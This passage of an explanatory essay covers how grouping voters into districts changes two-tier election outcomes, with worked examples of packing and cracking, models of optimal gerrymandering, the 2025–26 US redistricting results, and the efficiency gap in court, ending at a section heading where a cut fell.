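# How the Grouping of Voters Changes the Result of Two-Tier Aggregation

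## Why the same votes can give different results

Many elections count votes in two steps. Voters cast ballots in a district, state or other unit, each unit produces a result, and a further rule combines these results into one overall outcome. Parliamentary elections in Britain and Canada and elections to the United States Congress work this way. The outcome can depend on which voters share a unit, so dividing the same electorate differently can change the winner even if everyone votes the same way as before.

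Drawing the boundaries to exploit this is called gerrymandering. *Gerrymandering* (Dimunation, 2024) traces the word to the Boston Gazette of 26 March 1812, which combined "salamander" with the name of Elbridge Gerry, the Massachusetts governor who had signed a bill redrawing the state senate districts in his party's favour. The two parties' votes were nearly equal, according to *The map that popularized the word 'gerrymander'* (Miller, 2018), but one party won 29 of the 40 seats.

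### The parts of a two-tier election

A *unit* is a group of voters whose votes officials count together first. A *partition* assigns every voter to exactly one unit. In elections, a partition is usually called a map, and the *mapmaker* is whoever chooses it, whether a legislature, a commission or a court. A *two-tier rule* picks a result in each unit and then combines the unit results into one outcome. The *pooled total* is the count of all votes, ignoring units.

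Bervoets and Merlin (2010) formalize this in *Gerrymander-proof Representative Democracies*. They divide a fixed set of voters into a smaller number of non-empty units. The result in each unit depends only on its own members' ballots. The top rule then picks the final winner using only the list of unit winners, for instance (a, b, b). The list contains no margins or head counts, so a candidate who won a unit by one vote appears on it exactly like a candidate who won it unanimously.

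To find the winner under a two-tier rule, we therefore need to know the partition as well as the ballots, whereas the ballots alone determine the winner under an ordinary voting rule.

### Nine voters, then five

Suppose nine people choose between a and b. Five vote for a and four for b, so a leads the pooled total. Now suppose the same people are divided into three units of three. The majority in each unit decides who wins it, and whoever wins more units wins the election.

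One possible partition is aaa / abb / abb. Candidate a wins the first unit by three votes to none and loses each of the others by two to one. Candidate b therefore wins the election, two units to one, with four votes out of nine. If just one a voter in the first unit swaps places with one b voter in the second, the partition becomes aab / aab / abb, and a wins two units to one.

The map that defeats a combines two techniques, known as packing and cracking. *Packing* means concentrating a side's voters in few units, which it wins by larger margins than it needs. Three a voters are packed into one unit, where two would have been enough to win. *Cracking* means spreading a side's voters over many units so that it narrowly loses them. The other two a voters are split between two units, and each is outvoted by two b voters.

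There are 280 ways to divide nine people into three units of three, and b wins in 60 of them. For b to win, two units must each contain two b voters, which leaves a third unit made up entirely of a voters. There are 10 ways to choose those three a voters and 6 ways to divide the four b voters equally between the two remaining a voters. A map drawn at random would therefore usually elect the pooled winner, but a mapmaker who preferred b would have 60 maps to choose from. Larger electorates leave more room to change the result. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (Mori, 2026) observes that redrawing can nearly double a party's representation in a two-party system.

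Bervoets and Merlin's own example has only five voters, three for a and two for b. There are again three units, but one has three members and the others have one each. If all three a voters share the large unit, the partition is aaa / b / b and b wins two units to one. If one a voter is alone in a unit and the other two share the large unit with a b voter, the partition is a / aab / b and a wins.

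When the candidate with fewer votes wins, as b does in both examples, political scientists call it an inversion. *Inversions in US Presidential Elections* (Geruso, Spears and Talesara, 2019) counts four between 1836 and 2016. An inversion does not prove gerrymandering, since nobody redraws state borders before a presidential election. *On Avoiding Vote Swapping*, a later paper by Bervoets and Merlin, notes that the gap between the two counts can be defended as a deliberate feature of representative democracy, which gives different weights to different categories of people. The pooled total is a useful benchmark, but a country may have reasons not to let it alone decide the result.

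### What a majority count discards

The cause becomes visible if we write down a's margin in each unit, meaning a's votes minus b's.

| Voters | Partition | Margins for a | Sum of margins | Units won, a to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | aaa / abb / abb | +3, −1, −1 | +1 | 1 to 2 |
| Nine | aab / aab / abb | +1, +1, −1 | +1 | 2 to 1 |
| Five | aaa / b / b | +3, −1, −1 | +1 | 1 to 2 |
| Five | a / aab / b | +1, +1, −1 | +1 | 2 to 1 |

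The pooled winner depends on the sum of the margins. That sum is the same under every partition, because moving a voter only moves one vote from one unit's margin to another's. The two-tier winner depends on how many margins are positive and how many are negative. The majority count in each unit discards the size of the margin, so a margin of +3 wins one unit, just as a margin of +1 does. Moving voters between units changes how much of each side's support is discarded, which can change the two-tier winner.

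Chambers (2005), in *An axiomatic theory of political representation*, describes the winner-take-all step as treating every voter in a unit as though they had voted for the unit's winner. Under aaa / abb / abb, this turns two a ballots into b ballots, so a true count of 5 to 4 for a becomes 6 to 3 for b. Under aab / aab / abb, it turns two b ballots into a ballots and one a ballot into a b ballot, which gives 6 to 3 for a. The first map reverses a's lead and the second enlarges it, so only the second elects the winner of the pooled vote.

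If each unit reported its full tally and the top rule added the tallies up, the first map would report 3–0, 1–2 and 1–2, and the second 2–1, 2–1 and 1–2. Both add up to 5–4. The partition could not matter, because a sum does not depend on how the numbers are grouped. Chambers points out that perfectly proportional representation, which gives each party representatives in exact proportion to its votes, has this property. The proportions must be exact, however. A district with three seats cannot divide them 5 to 4, and rounding to whole seats again discards some of the tally.

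Percentages without head counts would not be enough either. In the five-voter example, a's shares under aaa / b / b are 100%, 0% and 0%, which average 33%, although a has 60% of the votes. Under a / aab / b the average is 56%. The shares give the correct total only if each is weighted by the number of voters in its group. Mori connects this with the fact that replacing every number in a group with the group's average leaves the overall average unchanged. Majority winners lack this property, so few two-tier rules are *gerrymander-proof*, meaning that they give the same outcome under every allowed partition.

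### Effects that are easy to confuse with redrawing

Several other things can drive a wedge between votes and results, and they often occur together with redrawing.

The oldest cause is unequal unit size, or malapportionment. If a small unit and a large one each choose one winner, and the winners count equally, a voter in the small unit has more influence. Bervoets and Merlin mention the English borough of Old Sarum, which dwindled to three houses and seven voters. The US Supreme Court ended large inequalities between congressional districts in *Wesberry v. Sanders* (1964), while French law has tolerated differences of about 20%. Units can become unequal even when their boundaries stay the same, because people move.

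A mapmaker who can also vary unit sizes, however, has much more freedom. Bervoets and Merlin's paper on vote swapping includes a case with 48 voters in three equal units, 30 of them for c, 12 for a and 6 for b. Whoever has the most votes in a unit wins it. No regrouping can defeat c if every unit must have 16 voters. If sizes can vary, the mapmaker can put all 30 c voters into one unit and split the rest evenly between the other two, so that a wins both of those.

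Giving larger units more weight at the top does not stop the grouping from changing the result. If the unit of three counts three times in the five-voter example, candidate a wins under both maps in the table. But the partition abb / a / a, which elected a when units counted equally, now elects b by a weight of three to two. In the nine-voter example, these weights change nothing because all units have the same size. Unequal weights can also distort results themselves if a constitution gives some units more weight than their number of voters justifies. The discarded margin is a separate problem that persists even when sizes and weights are fair.

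Districts with equal populations can still cast different numbers of ballots. Grofman, Koetzle and Brunell (1997), in *An Integrated Perspective on the Three Potential Sources of Partisan Bias*, distinguish malapportionment, differences in turnout, and the geographic distribution of each party's votes. They define partisan bias as one party needing a smaller share of the vote than another to win the same share of the seats. Packing and cracking change the distribution of votes, but it can also be lopsided simply because of where people live.

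Strategic voting leaves the map alone and changes the ballots. Bervoets and Merlin's illustration has three units of ten voters, with the following votes:

| Candidate | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Pooled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| c | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

Candidate c has the most votes in every unit and wins all three. Suppose b's supporters prefer a to c. If all six vote for a, then a wins units 2 and 3 by six votes to four, and therefore wins the election. The pooled total is now 16 for a, none for b and 14 for c, so anyone comparing the totals could see that people had voted differently.

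In vote swapping, supporters of different candidates trade votes across units. Two b supporters in unit 2 and two in unit 3 agree to vote for a, and in return the four a supporters in unit 1, where a has no chance, vote for b. Candidate a then wins units 2 and 3 by five votes to four, and the pooled total is still 10, 6 and 14. A British website claimed to have arranged 21,410 swaps between Green and Labour supporters in 2015, and an American appeals court held in 2007 that the Constitution protects vote-swapping mechanisms.

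Swapping is closely related to redrawing. When two voters in different units trade ballots, the tallies change exactly as if the two had kept their ballots and traded places. Bervoets and Merlin prove more generally that, when the rule inside each unit ignores voters' names, a two-tier rule is immune to swaps if and only if it is immune to redrawing with fixed unit sizes. A swap requires two willing voters, though, while a mapmaker can move people from one unit to another without asking them.

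### The same problem in statistics

The argument also applies to data other than votes. Geographers face the same difficulty, which they call the *modifiable areal unit problem*, when they work with figures for areas instead of individuals. The boundaries of the areas are largely arbitrary, and different boundaries can give different results from the same underlying data. According to Wong's *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (2004), Gehlke and Biehl noticed part of the problem in 1934, and Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor named it in 1979.

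The areal unit problem has two components. A *scale effect* appears when small areas are merged or large ones are split. A *zoning effect* appears when boundaries move but the number of areas stays the same. UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, a reference entry for students of geographic information science, draws the same distinction. Redrawing a fixed number of electoral districts falls under zoning. Taylor showed in the 1970s that changing the boundaries of American congressional districts and British constituencies, while keeping their sizes constant, could change election results. Johnston and Jones, in *A classic that wasn't*, class this as an instance of the areal unit problem, although nobody made the connection at the time.

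Wong's example outside elections is the population of Washington, D.C., in the 2000 census, which was about 69.2% non-white. Averaging the non-white percentages of the city's 188 census tracts gives 72.4%, while averaging those of 27 postal zip code areas gives 56.1%. Both averages describe the same residents, but they give every area equal weight whatever its population. They therefore discard the number of people in each area, whereas a majority vote discards the margin. Grouping also changes the correlations between variables. The correlation between an area's number of white residents and its number of elderly residents is 0.28 across the city's 433 block groups, which are subdivisions of the tracts, and 0.32 across the tracts.

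Openshaw and Alvanides conclude in *Designing Zoning Systems for representation of socio-economic data* that no map of such data is objective, because a nearly endless number of others could be drawn from the same records. They want researchers to design zones for a stated purpose instead of accepting the areas the census office supplies. Wong describes a more cautious approach of repeating the analysis on several sets of boundaries and reporting the whole range of answers.

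## What limits the mapmaker: uncertain votes, geography and computation

In the nine-voter example, a mapmaker who wanted b to win could read the ballots first, put any voter in any unit and check all 280 partitions. Nobody who draws real districts can do this, because people vote after the map is finished, they live in particular places, and a state has far more possible maps than a computer can list.

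### Drawing a map before anyone votes

Suppose a party expects 450 of 1,000 votes, and its mapmaker must form ten units of 100 voters. If the forecast were certain, 51 votes would be enough to win a unit and any more would be better used elsewhere. Since it is not certain, the mapmaker adds a margin of safety. Here are two ways to do so:

| Expected votes for the party | Units won if the forecast is right | After a 3-point swing against it | After a 5-point swing against it |
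|---|---|---|---|
| 54 in eight units, 9 in two | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 60 in seven units, 10 in three | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The first map gives the mapmaker's party an extra unit in a normal year, but the party loses all its units once the swing against it passes four points. Under the second map, the party keeps its units until the swing passes ten points.

To choose between them, the mapmaker needs to know how likely such swings are. Let p be the chance of an adverse swing of more than four points and q the chance of one of more than ten. On average the first map wins 8(1 − p) units and the second 7(1 − q). If swings of more than ten points never happen, the first map is better only when p is below one in eight. A party that trusts its forecast will therefore spread its voters more thinly than one that does not. American political writers use the word "dummymander" for a map that loses seats for the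 party that drew it.

These averages are the same whether the units swing together or separately. But how they swing matters to a party that needs a majority, because it can lose all eight units in one election if they move together.

### Which voters belong together

The mapmaker must also decide which supporters to put in a unit with which opponents. Economists have worked out the best map under several assumptions about uncertainty, and their answers conflict.

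*The Economics of Partisan Gerrymandering* (Kolotilin and Wolitzky, 2026) begins with the case where the mapmaker knows every vote. A party supported by a share m of the voters, with m below one half, packs opponents making up 1 − 2m of the electorate into units it does not contest. It divides the remaining 2m into units that are half supporters and half opponents, and wins all of them if ties go its way. With 45% of the voters, it can win 90% of the units. A party with a majority makes every unit a copy of the whole electorate and wins them all.

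Guillermo Owen and Bernard Grofman analysed the case of uncertain votes in 1988. Their model is equivalent to one with two types of voter, as Kolotilin and Wolitzky point out, and the resulting map looks much like the one for known votes. The mapmaker gives up some units, fills them with the people least likely to support the party, and spreads everyone else evenly over the other units. With two types, the proportion of each type describes a unit completely, so the mapmaker has to decide how many likely supporters to put in a unit, but not which ones.

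When supporters differ in loyalty, the result depends on which supporters are placed in which unit. In *Optimal Gerrymandering*, Friedman and Holden (2008) let voters range continuously from one extreme to the other and concluded that a mapmaker should "sometimes pack, but never crack". By cracking they mean giving all the winnable units the same mix of voters. This matches the usual sense of the term, because it spreads opponents across units where they narrowly lose.

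In one of their examples, voters are spread evenly along a line from −1 on the far left to +1 on the far right. In an ordinary year, everyone above 0 votes for the right-wing party. That party's mapmaker must form two units of equal size. Before the election, opinion shifts by an amount between −1 and +1, with every value equally likely. A voter at 0.5 stays with the party unless opinion moves left by more than 0.5, so the party has a 75% chance of getting that vote.

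If the mapmaker spreads the party's supporters evenly, half the voters in each unit are above 0, some of them only just, so the party loses both majorities if opinion moves left at all. It has a 50% chance of winning each unit, and its expected number of wins is 1. Friedman and Holden instead put everyone above 0.5 in one unit and everyone between 0 and 0.5 in the other, and fill the other half of each unit with opponents. The party then keeps its majority in the first unit after any leftward shift of up to 0.5, which gives it a 75% chance there. Its chance in the second unit is still 50%. With the same voters, the expected number of wins rises from 1 to 1.25.

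The gain arises because the voter in the middle of a unit decides who wins it. In an evenly mixed unit, that voter is a waverer, and the most loyal supporters are far more loyal than they need to be. Grouping the loyal supporters together makes one of them the deciding voter. In Friedman and Holden's model, a mapmaker with precise information about voters matches the most extreme opponents with a slightly larger number of the most extreme supporters, then repeats this with the next most extreme, working towards the centre.

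Kolotilin and Wolitzky trace the disagreement to the type of uncertainty that dominates. In their model a person votes for the mapmaker's party if

s ≥ r + t,

where s is the person's known leaning, r is a shock that hits everyone in the unit, and t is a shock peculiar to that person. If r is the main source of uncertainty, voters move together and keep their order, so a strong supporter reliably outvotes a strong opponent. Friedman and Holden's main results belong to this case. If t is the main source, even strong supporters sometimes vote the other way. What counts then is roughly the sum of everybody's probabilities of supporting the party, and it makes little difference whether a few loyal people or many lukewarm ones supply it.

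Kolotilin and Wolitzky used precinct results from the 2016, 2018 and 2020 House elections to find out which case is realistic. Most precincts were much closer to 50–50 than to the near-unanimous votes expected if shared shocks dominated, so individual uncertainty is much larger than shared uncertainty. The exact optimum still puts a single type of voter in each of the weaker units and pairs two types in each of the stronger ones. But packing and cracking comes close to this optimum for a party with minority support, and identical units come close for a party with majority support. This may be why mapmakers rarely draw anything like Friedman and Holden's pairs of extremes.

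I would put more weight on the precinct evidence than on the elegance of either solution.

A mapmaker moves whole precincts rather than individual voters, and few precincts are as one-sided as the voters at the ends of Friedman and Holden's line.

### The American maps of 2025–26

States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 President Trump urged Republican states to redraw theirs early to protect a narrow House majority, and Democratic states responded. By June 2026 ten states had new maps, according to *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (Lieb, 2026). Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats: five in Texas, four in Florida, two in Ohio, and one each in Missouri, North Carolina, Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama. Democrats hoped to gain five in California and one in Utah, where a judge had imposed the map. About two in five Americans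 lived in the ten states.

In April 2026, the Supreme Court's ruling in *Louisiana v. Callais* removed part of a legal limit on mapmakers by weakening the Voting Rights Act's protection for districts with a Black majority. Louisiana then eliminated one such district, which the Court had struck down as an illegal racial gerrymander, and Tennessee divided another in Memphis. Missouri's map never took effect because courts blocked it and voters then rejected it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026). That left nine states voting under new maps, and 15 Republican targets.

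Before the election, analysts thought the maps would help Republicans considerably. In *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026), Axios calculated that Democrats now had to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 4.9 points to win the House, up from 3.1. In May, Decision Desk HQ predicted in *Don't be a dummy about 2026 gerrymandering* that the maps would mostly work as intended, because only five of the 51 Republican seats in the states it examined were less than 10 points more Republican than the country. In September, Axios estimated the net Republican advantage at about nine seats in *The math behind a Democratic wave — or a GOP upset* (2026), but warned that some of those seats depended on an electorate like 2024's.

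The electorate turned out to be very different, and Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats. The Associated Press estimated that Trump would have won more than 54% of the 2024 vote in all but one of the districts that Republicans had redrawn as targets. In most years those districts would be fairly safe. But Trende (2026) calculated in *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?* that the median district in North Carolina swung about 17.4 points towards the Democrats compared with the 2024 presidential margin. That swing in the margin takes about 8.7 points off a party's vote share, enough to reduce 54% to about 45%.

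By 5 November, Republicans had taken only two of their 15 targets, one in Texas and one in Tennessee. Democrats had held 11, and two races remained uncalled, according to the list in *Who won the redistricting war?* (Oppenheim, 2026). Democrats had won all six of their own targets.

*Why Republican redistricting flopped* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Democrats held three targeted districts in Florida by roughly four to five points. Those districts might have flipped in a slightly better year for Republicans. In southern Texas, the forecast was wrong. Republicans had relied on Latino voters who moved towards Trump in 2024, but Henry Cuellar held one targeted district by 65.8% to 29.6% and Vicente Gonzalez held another by 55.6% to 39.8%. A safety margin based on the average national swing gives little protection when one group of voters swings much further than the rest.

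### Whether the maps backfired

A new map backfires if the old map would have won the party more seats with the same votes. Texas Republicans took one of their five target seats and lost two they already held. Hammann and Birenbaum (2026), in *Texas Republicans’ gerrymander backfires as Democrats gain ground in U.S. House delegation*, called this a backfire, and many others reached the same verdict nationally. But a map can miss its targets and still win the party at least as many seats as the old one would have.

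Rakich (2026) made this comparison for the election news site Votebeat in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* Rakich concluded that Republicans probably won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps, with gains in Texas and Florida and a possible dummymander in North Carolina.

Trende made a similar comparison with a method simple enough to follow by hand. For each state, Trende compared every district's House margin with its 2024 presidential margin, took the median difference, and applied that swing to the districts of the old map. The votes were still being counted at the time, so the results are provisional:

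| State | Seats sought | Outcome on the new map | Estimate for the old map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 Republican | Republicans gained one and lost two | The same two lost, the gain unlikely |
| North Carolina | 1 Republican | 10–4 Democratic | 10–4 Democratic |
| Florida | 4 Republican | Democrats held at least three | Republicans might have lost two more seats |
| Tennessee | 1 Republican | One gained, another probably lost | Neither change |
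| California | 5 Democratic | Democrats gained all five | Republicans cut from nine seats to five, perhaps four |
| Utah | 1 Democratic | Democrats gained one | Republicans could have lost three |

In Utah, the court's map packed Salt Lake City's Democrats into one district and gave them a safe seat, but the old map, which had split them up, might have given them three seats in a Democratic landslide. California's redraw may have gained Democrats little, because Republicans would probably have lost four or five of their nine seats there from the swing alone.

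The method assumes that people would have cast the same votes under either map, and Trende gives several reasons to doubt it. The Callais ruling may have raised Black turnout. Redrawn districts also gave incumbents voters who didn't know them. About three in five voting-age residents were new to the Texas district where Monica De La Cruz, a Republican, lost her seat. Different boundaries might have attracted different challengers. These effects could easily change the answer in a close state such as North Carolina, but they would have to be large and mostly in one direction to overturn the national estimate.

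A New York Times analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), also found that only North Carolina's map had backfired, and barely. The effect was much larger when the analysis compared the result with maps drawn everywhere without regard to party. Under those maps, Democrats might have come close to two thirds of the House (290 seats), with nearly 20 more seats in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone. Most of that difference comes from boundaries already in place before 2025, so it is weak evidence about whether the latest redraw was a mistake.

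### Where voters live

Friedman and Holden leave geography out of their model, as do Kolotilin and Wolitzky. They have some reason to, because requiring a district to be connected restricts its shape less than it might seem. Friedman and Holden describe a Florida district that ran for ninety miles along the coast and was only a few hundred metres wide in places. But a district of any shape still has to be made from existing neighbourhoods.

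Suppose the nine voters from the earlier example live on a three-by-three grid, and each unit must consist of three connected squares. Only 10 of the 280 partitions are still allowed. Whether b can win now depends on who lives where:

| | Mixed neighbourhood | Clustered neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | a b a | a a a |
| Middle row | b a b | a b b |
| Bottom row | a b a | a b b |
| Connected maps that elect b | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

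To elect b, a map must pack three a voters into one unit. In the mixed neighbourhood no two a voters live side by side, so no connected unit can contain three of them. In the clustered neighbourhood, a mapmaker who knows nothing about the voters elects b, with four votes out of nine, by cutting the grid into either three rows or three columns.

Jowei Chen and Jonathan Rodden found the same effect in real elections. In *Unintentional Gerrymandering* (2013), they had a computer join neighbouring precincts into districts without using voting data, then worked out who would have won each district from the precinct results of the 2000 presidential election. Florida was the clearest test, because only 537 of almost six million votes separated George W. Bush and Al Gore there. Bush nevertheless won a clear majority of the districts on the computer's maps. Democrats were concentrated in large cities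 and smaller industrial towns, where they won by wide margins, while Republicans were spread more evenly over the rest of the state.

A party's voters can also be spread too evenly for any lawful map to win it a seat, as has happened to Republicans in Massachusetts. They often receive between 30% and 40% of the two-party vote in statewide elections, but as of 2019 none had won a House seat since 1994. About 6% of the statewide vote can be enough to win one of the state's nine districts. If a mapmaker could place voters individually, a party with a third of them could win six of the nine seats by the formula for known votes. But Moon Duchin and colleagues found in *Locating the Representational Baseline* (2019) that, for several of the elections they studied, every lawful map would have elected nine Democrats.

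One can prove such a result without drawing the maps, by ranking the precincts by Republican margin per resident and adding them together from the top of the list. The combined margin grows at first, then shrinks as Democratic precincts are added. If it reaches zero before the precincts have enough residents for a district, no district-sized set of precincts has a Republican majority, whatever its shape. The obstacle in Massachusetts is that Republican voters have Democratic neighbours almost everywhere, so a mapmaker cannot include the Republicans without also including the Democrats.

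A lopsided result is therefore weak evidence of a mapmaker's intentions, and so are national figures. Rasmussen Reports' *The 2026 House Map Is No More Favorable to Republicans* put the median House district 3.4 points to the right of the country on the 2026 map, compared with 4.3 points in 2018, but this number combines the effects of where voters live and how districts are drawn. Schoof (2026), in *Some votes are more equal than others*, tried to separate the two effects by comparing the actual maps with neutral, computer-drawn maps of the same voters in the same places. The drawing of the 2026 maps favoured Democrats by a total of 12 seats in some states and Republicans by a total of 22 in others, a net Republican advantage of 10.

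### How hard it is to find the best map

A 3-by-3 grid of squares can be divided into three connected units of equal size in 10 ways. A 9-by-9 grid can be divided into nine such units in about 706 trillion ways, and a real state has thousands of precincts. No mapmaker can compare all the possible maps, so the question is whether some shortcut always finds the best one.

There is probably no fast method that always finds a winning map when one exists. *Divide and Conquer* (2017), by Yoad Lewenberg, Omer Lev and Jeffrey Rosenschein, studies a version of the problem in which everyone votes at the nearest ballot box and the manipulator chooses where to put the boxes. It proves that deciding whether a chosen candidate can win is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for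 which nobody knows a fast method. *Gerrymandering Over Graphs* (2018), by Amittai Cohen-Zemach, Lewenberg and Rosenschein, proves the same for voters linked in a network, which the manipulator must divide into connected pieces.

These results concern the worst case. Some networks may take every known method impossibly long, but the results do not show that Ohio or Texas is one of them. Both papers also report tests of greedy methods, which improve a map one step at a time without looking far ahead. These often found arrangements that favoured the chosen candidate. A party also does not need the best possible map, because one that wins nearly as many seats will serve it almost as well.

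Friedman and Holden write that in the 1970s mapmakers worked on large floor maps with dry-erase markers, and each plan took hours to draw and was difficult to change. By the 2000s they could load census files into a computer and compare many plans quickly. The Republican mapmakers of 2025–26 easily found districts that Trump would have carried comfortably in 2024, but they could not be sure how those districts would vote in 2026.

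Computational hardness is a more serious obstacle to judging a map than to drawing one. A mapmaker can stop at a good map, but a court that wants to know how close a map comes to the most extreme one possible may be unable to compute that extreme.

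## The efficiency gap

A court that cannot compute the most extreme possible map needs another way to judge how far a map favours one party. In *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap* (2015), the law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos and the political scientist Eric McGhee proposed a measure that anyone can calculate from election results. They start from the observation that packing and cracking both leave a party with votes that win it nothing. A *wasted vote* is a vote for a loser, or a vote for a winner beyond the half needed to win the unit. The *efficiency gap* is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all votes cast.

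### Counting the wasted votes

Suppose party A has 400 votes and party B has 600, and a mapmaker must form ten units of 100 voters. Here are three possible maps:

| | A's votes in each unit | Units A wins | A's wasted votes | B's wasted votes | Gap in A's favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 40 in all ten | 0 | 400 | 100 | −30% |
| Map 2 | 55 in seven, 5 in three | 7 | 50 | 450 | +40% |
| Map 3 | 70 in four, 20 in six | 4 | 200 | 300 | +10% |

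Under Map 1, A loses every unit and wastes all 400 of its votes. B wins each unit with ten votes more than half, so it wastes 100 in total. B's waste minus A's is −300, or −30% of the 1,000 votes. Under Map 2, A wastes five votes in every unit, whether it wins or loses, and B wastes 45. Under Map 3, A wastes 20 votes in every unit and B wastes 30.

Some accounts, including Petry's *How the Efficiency Gap Works*, set the winning threshold at 51 votes instead of 50. This barely changes the result in units of 100 votes and makes no practical difference in real districts.

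If every unit casts the same number of votes, there is a shorter way to get the gap. Let V be A's share of the votes and S its share of the units. If A won nothing, it would waste all its votes, a share V of the total. Each unit it wins saves half a unit's worth of votes from being wasted, so A's waste is V − S/2. By the same reasoning, B's waste is (1 − V) − (1 − S)/2. Subtracting A's waste from B's gives

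gap in A's favour = (S − 1/2) − 2(V − 1/2).

For Map 1 this is −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, for Map 2 it is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, and for Map 3 it is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, the same as before.

The formula no longer includes the votes in individual units, only the totals of votes and seats. For this reason, *A formula goes to court* (Bernstein and Duchin, 2017) questions whether the gap measures packing and cracking. One of its examples is a heavily packed and cracked map that scores zero because both parties suffer equally. In any one election V is the same under every map, so ranking maps by their gap is the same as ranking them by the number of seats A wins. The formula adds only a zero point, which implies that a party with 40% of the votes should win 30% of the seats and a party with 60% should win 70%.

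### How large a gap is too large

Stephanopoulos and McGhee wanted courts to use the gap, so they had to propose a limit. They rejected a limit of zero because the Supreme Court had already accepted some partisanship as lawful, almost every existing map would fail, and the gap changes from one election to the next. Instead, they looked at elections from 1972 to 2012 and chose limits that only unusual maps had exceeded.

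They proposed a limit of 8% for the lower houses of state legislatures and two seats for congressional maps. A map at the limit was among the worst 12% of the period for state houses and the worst 14% for congressional maps. Both limits lie about 1.5 standard deviations from the average. They measured congressional maps in seats because all the states' representatives sit in one chamber, where an eight-point gap in California matters much more than the same gap in Connecticut.

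The gap also had to pass a *sensitivity test*. The analyst would shift the votes by up to 5.5 points in either direction for a state house, or 7.5 points for Congress, and recalculate the gap each time. A court would presume the map unconstitutional only if the gap kept favouring the same party. The state could then argue that the gap followed from a legitimate policy, such as keeping counties whole, or that where people lived made a smaller gap impossible. The challengers could answer by drawing a map that met the state's goals with a smaller gap.

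Seven congressional maps had gaps of at least two seats in 2012, all in the Republicans' favour. The sensitivity test ruled out Michigan, North Carolina and Texas, because plausible swings in the vote would have turned their gaps towards the Democrats. That left Florida, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia. The average congressional map favoured Democrats by about a quarter of a seat in the 1980s and Republicans by 1.2 seats in 2012. PlanScore's *Efficiency Gap*, a page on a website that evaluates district maps, lists extremes of 20.3% in favour of Republicans in North Carolina in 2012 and 20.3% in favour of Democrats in Texas in 1992.

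### Wisconsin and the Supreme Court

The main court test of the efficiency gap came from Wisconsin, where a Republican legislature had drawn the state assembly map. Republicans won 60 of the 99 seats in 2012 with less than half the vote, according to Vox's *A Wisconsin court case may be the last best hope*. In 2016 they won about 65% of the seats with 52% of the vote. Tapp's *Measuring Political Gerrymandering* (2018) applies the short formula to the 2016 figures and gets 0.15 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.11, or 11%. Bernstein and Duchin put the gaps for the three elections from 2012 to 2016 between 10% and 13%.

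In November 2016 a federal district court struck the map down, the first such ruling against a partisan gerrymander in 30 years. Challengers had to prove that the legislature intended to discriminate and that the map had that effect, and they won only if the state could not justify that effect on other grounds. The judges treated the efficiency gap as corroborating evidence of the effect, but a large gap was not enough on its own.

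The state appealed, and the challengers' hopes rested on Justice Anthony Kennedy. In a 2006 case, Kennedy had criticized an older measure, partisan bias, because it depended on the hypothetical result of a tied election. The efficiency gap uses the actual result. But in *Gill v. Whitford* (2018), the Supreme Court decided the case on standing, the requirement that people who sue show an injury of their own. Without disputing the arithmetic, the justices objected that the gap is a statewide average that measures how parties fare, whereas a voter's injury depends on how the mapmaker drew that voter's own district. As SCOTUSblog noted, this left open whether the gap was a valid legal standard. Kennedy retired before the Court returned to the question.

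It did so a year later in *Rucho v. Common Cause*, which it decided together with a case from Maryland. Republicans in North Carolina had designed a congressional map to elect ten Republicans and three Democrats, and Democrats had drawn the Maryland map. *Supreme Court Holds That Partisan Gerrymanders are Unreviewable*, a contemporary case note, reports the vote as 5–4. The majority held that federal courts cannot hear claims of partisan gerrymandering. According to Justia's summary of the opinion, *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), the majority reasoned that the Constitution contains no legal standard for choosing between different ideas of fairness, so the choice is political.

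Federal courts can no longer strike down a map on partisan grounds, however large its efficiency gap. State courts can still consider the gap under their state constitutions, and commissions can consider it when they draw maps. Stephanopoulos says in Democracy Docket's *Expert Q&A* that Michigan's commission was using it alongside other measures.

### The bonus for the larger party

Map 3 gives party A 40% of the seats for 40% of the votes. Its gap of 10% exceeds the proposed limit for a state house, even though many people would call that result fair. Stephanopoulos and McGhee acknowledge in a footnote that a party with 60% of both votes and seats has a gap of 10% against it. *Representation in District-Based Elections* (2026) likewise finds that a zero gap generally includes a bonus for the statewide winner.

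The defence is that winner-take-all districts normally give the larger party a bonus, and that equal waste is a principled way to set its size. *Symposium: The efficiency gap is a measure, not a test* (McGhee, 2017) adds that the formula restricts a legislature only as tightly as the legal limit does. With a limit of 8%, a party with 60% of the votes could win anything from 62% to 78% of the seats. This range still excludes the proportional share of 60%, and a proportional result passes only if the larger party has no more than 58% of the votes. The Wisconsin court's requirement of intent protects proportional maps better, because challengers would struggle to prove that a legislature drew such a map in order to discriminate.

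Bernstein and Duchin accept that such bonuses occur in real elections but see no persuasive argument that they should. The size of the bonus also depends on how one counts surplus votes. Judge Griesbach, who dissented in the Wisconsin case, illustrated this with a baseball game. A fan would say that a team that won 8–2 needed only three runs and wasted five. The efficiency gap's method counts five runs as needed, half of the ten scored, and only three as wasted.

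Veomett (2018) notes in *The Efficiency Gap, Voter Turnout, and the Efficiency Principle* that one could count the winner's whole lead over the loser as surplus, instead of half of it. With that definition, the 2 in the formula becomes a 3, and a party with 60% of the votes should win 80% of the seats. The size of the bonus under equal waste therefore depends on what counts as waste, and there are reasonable arguments for more than one definition.

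### Lopsided electorates and small states

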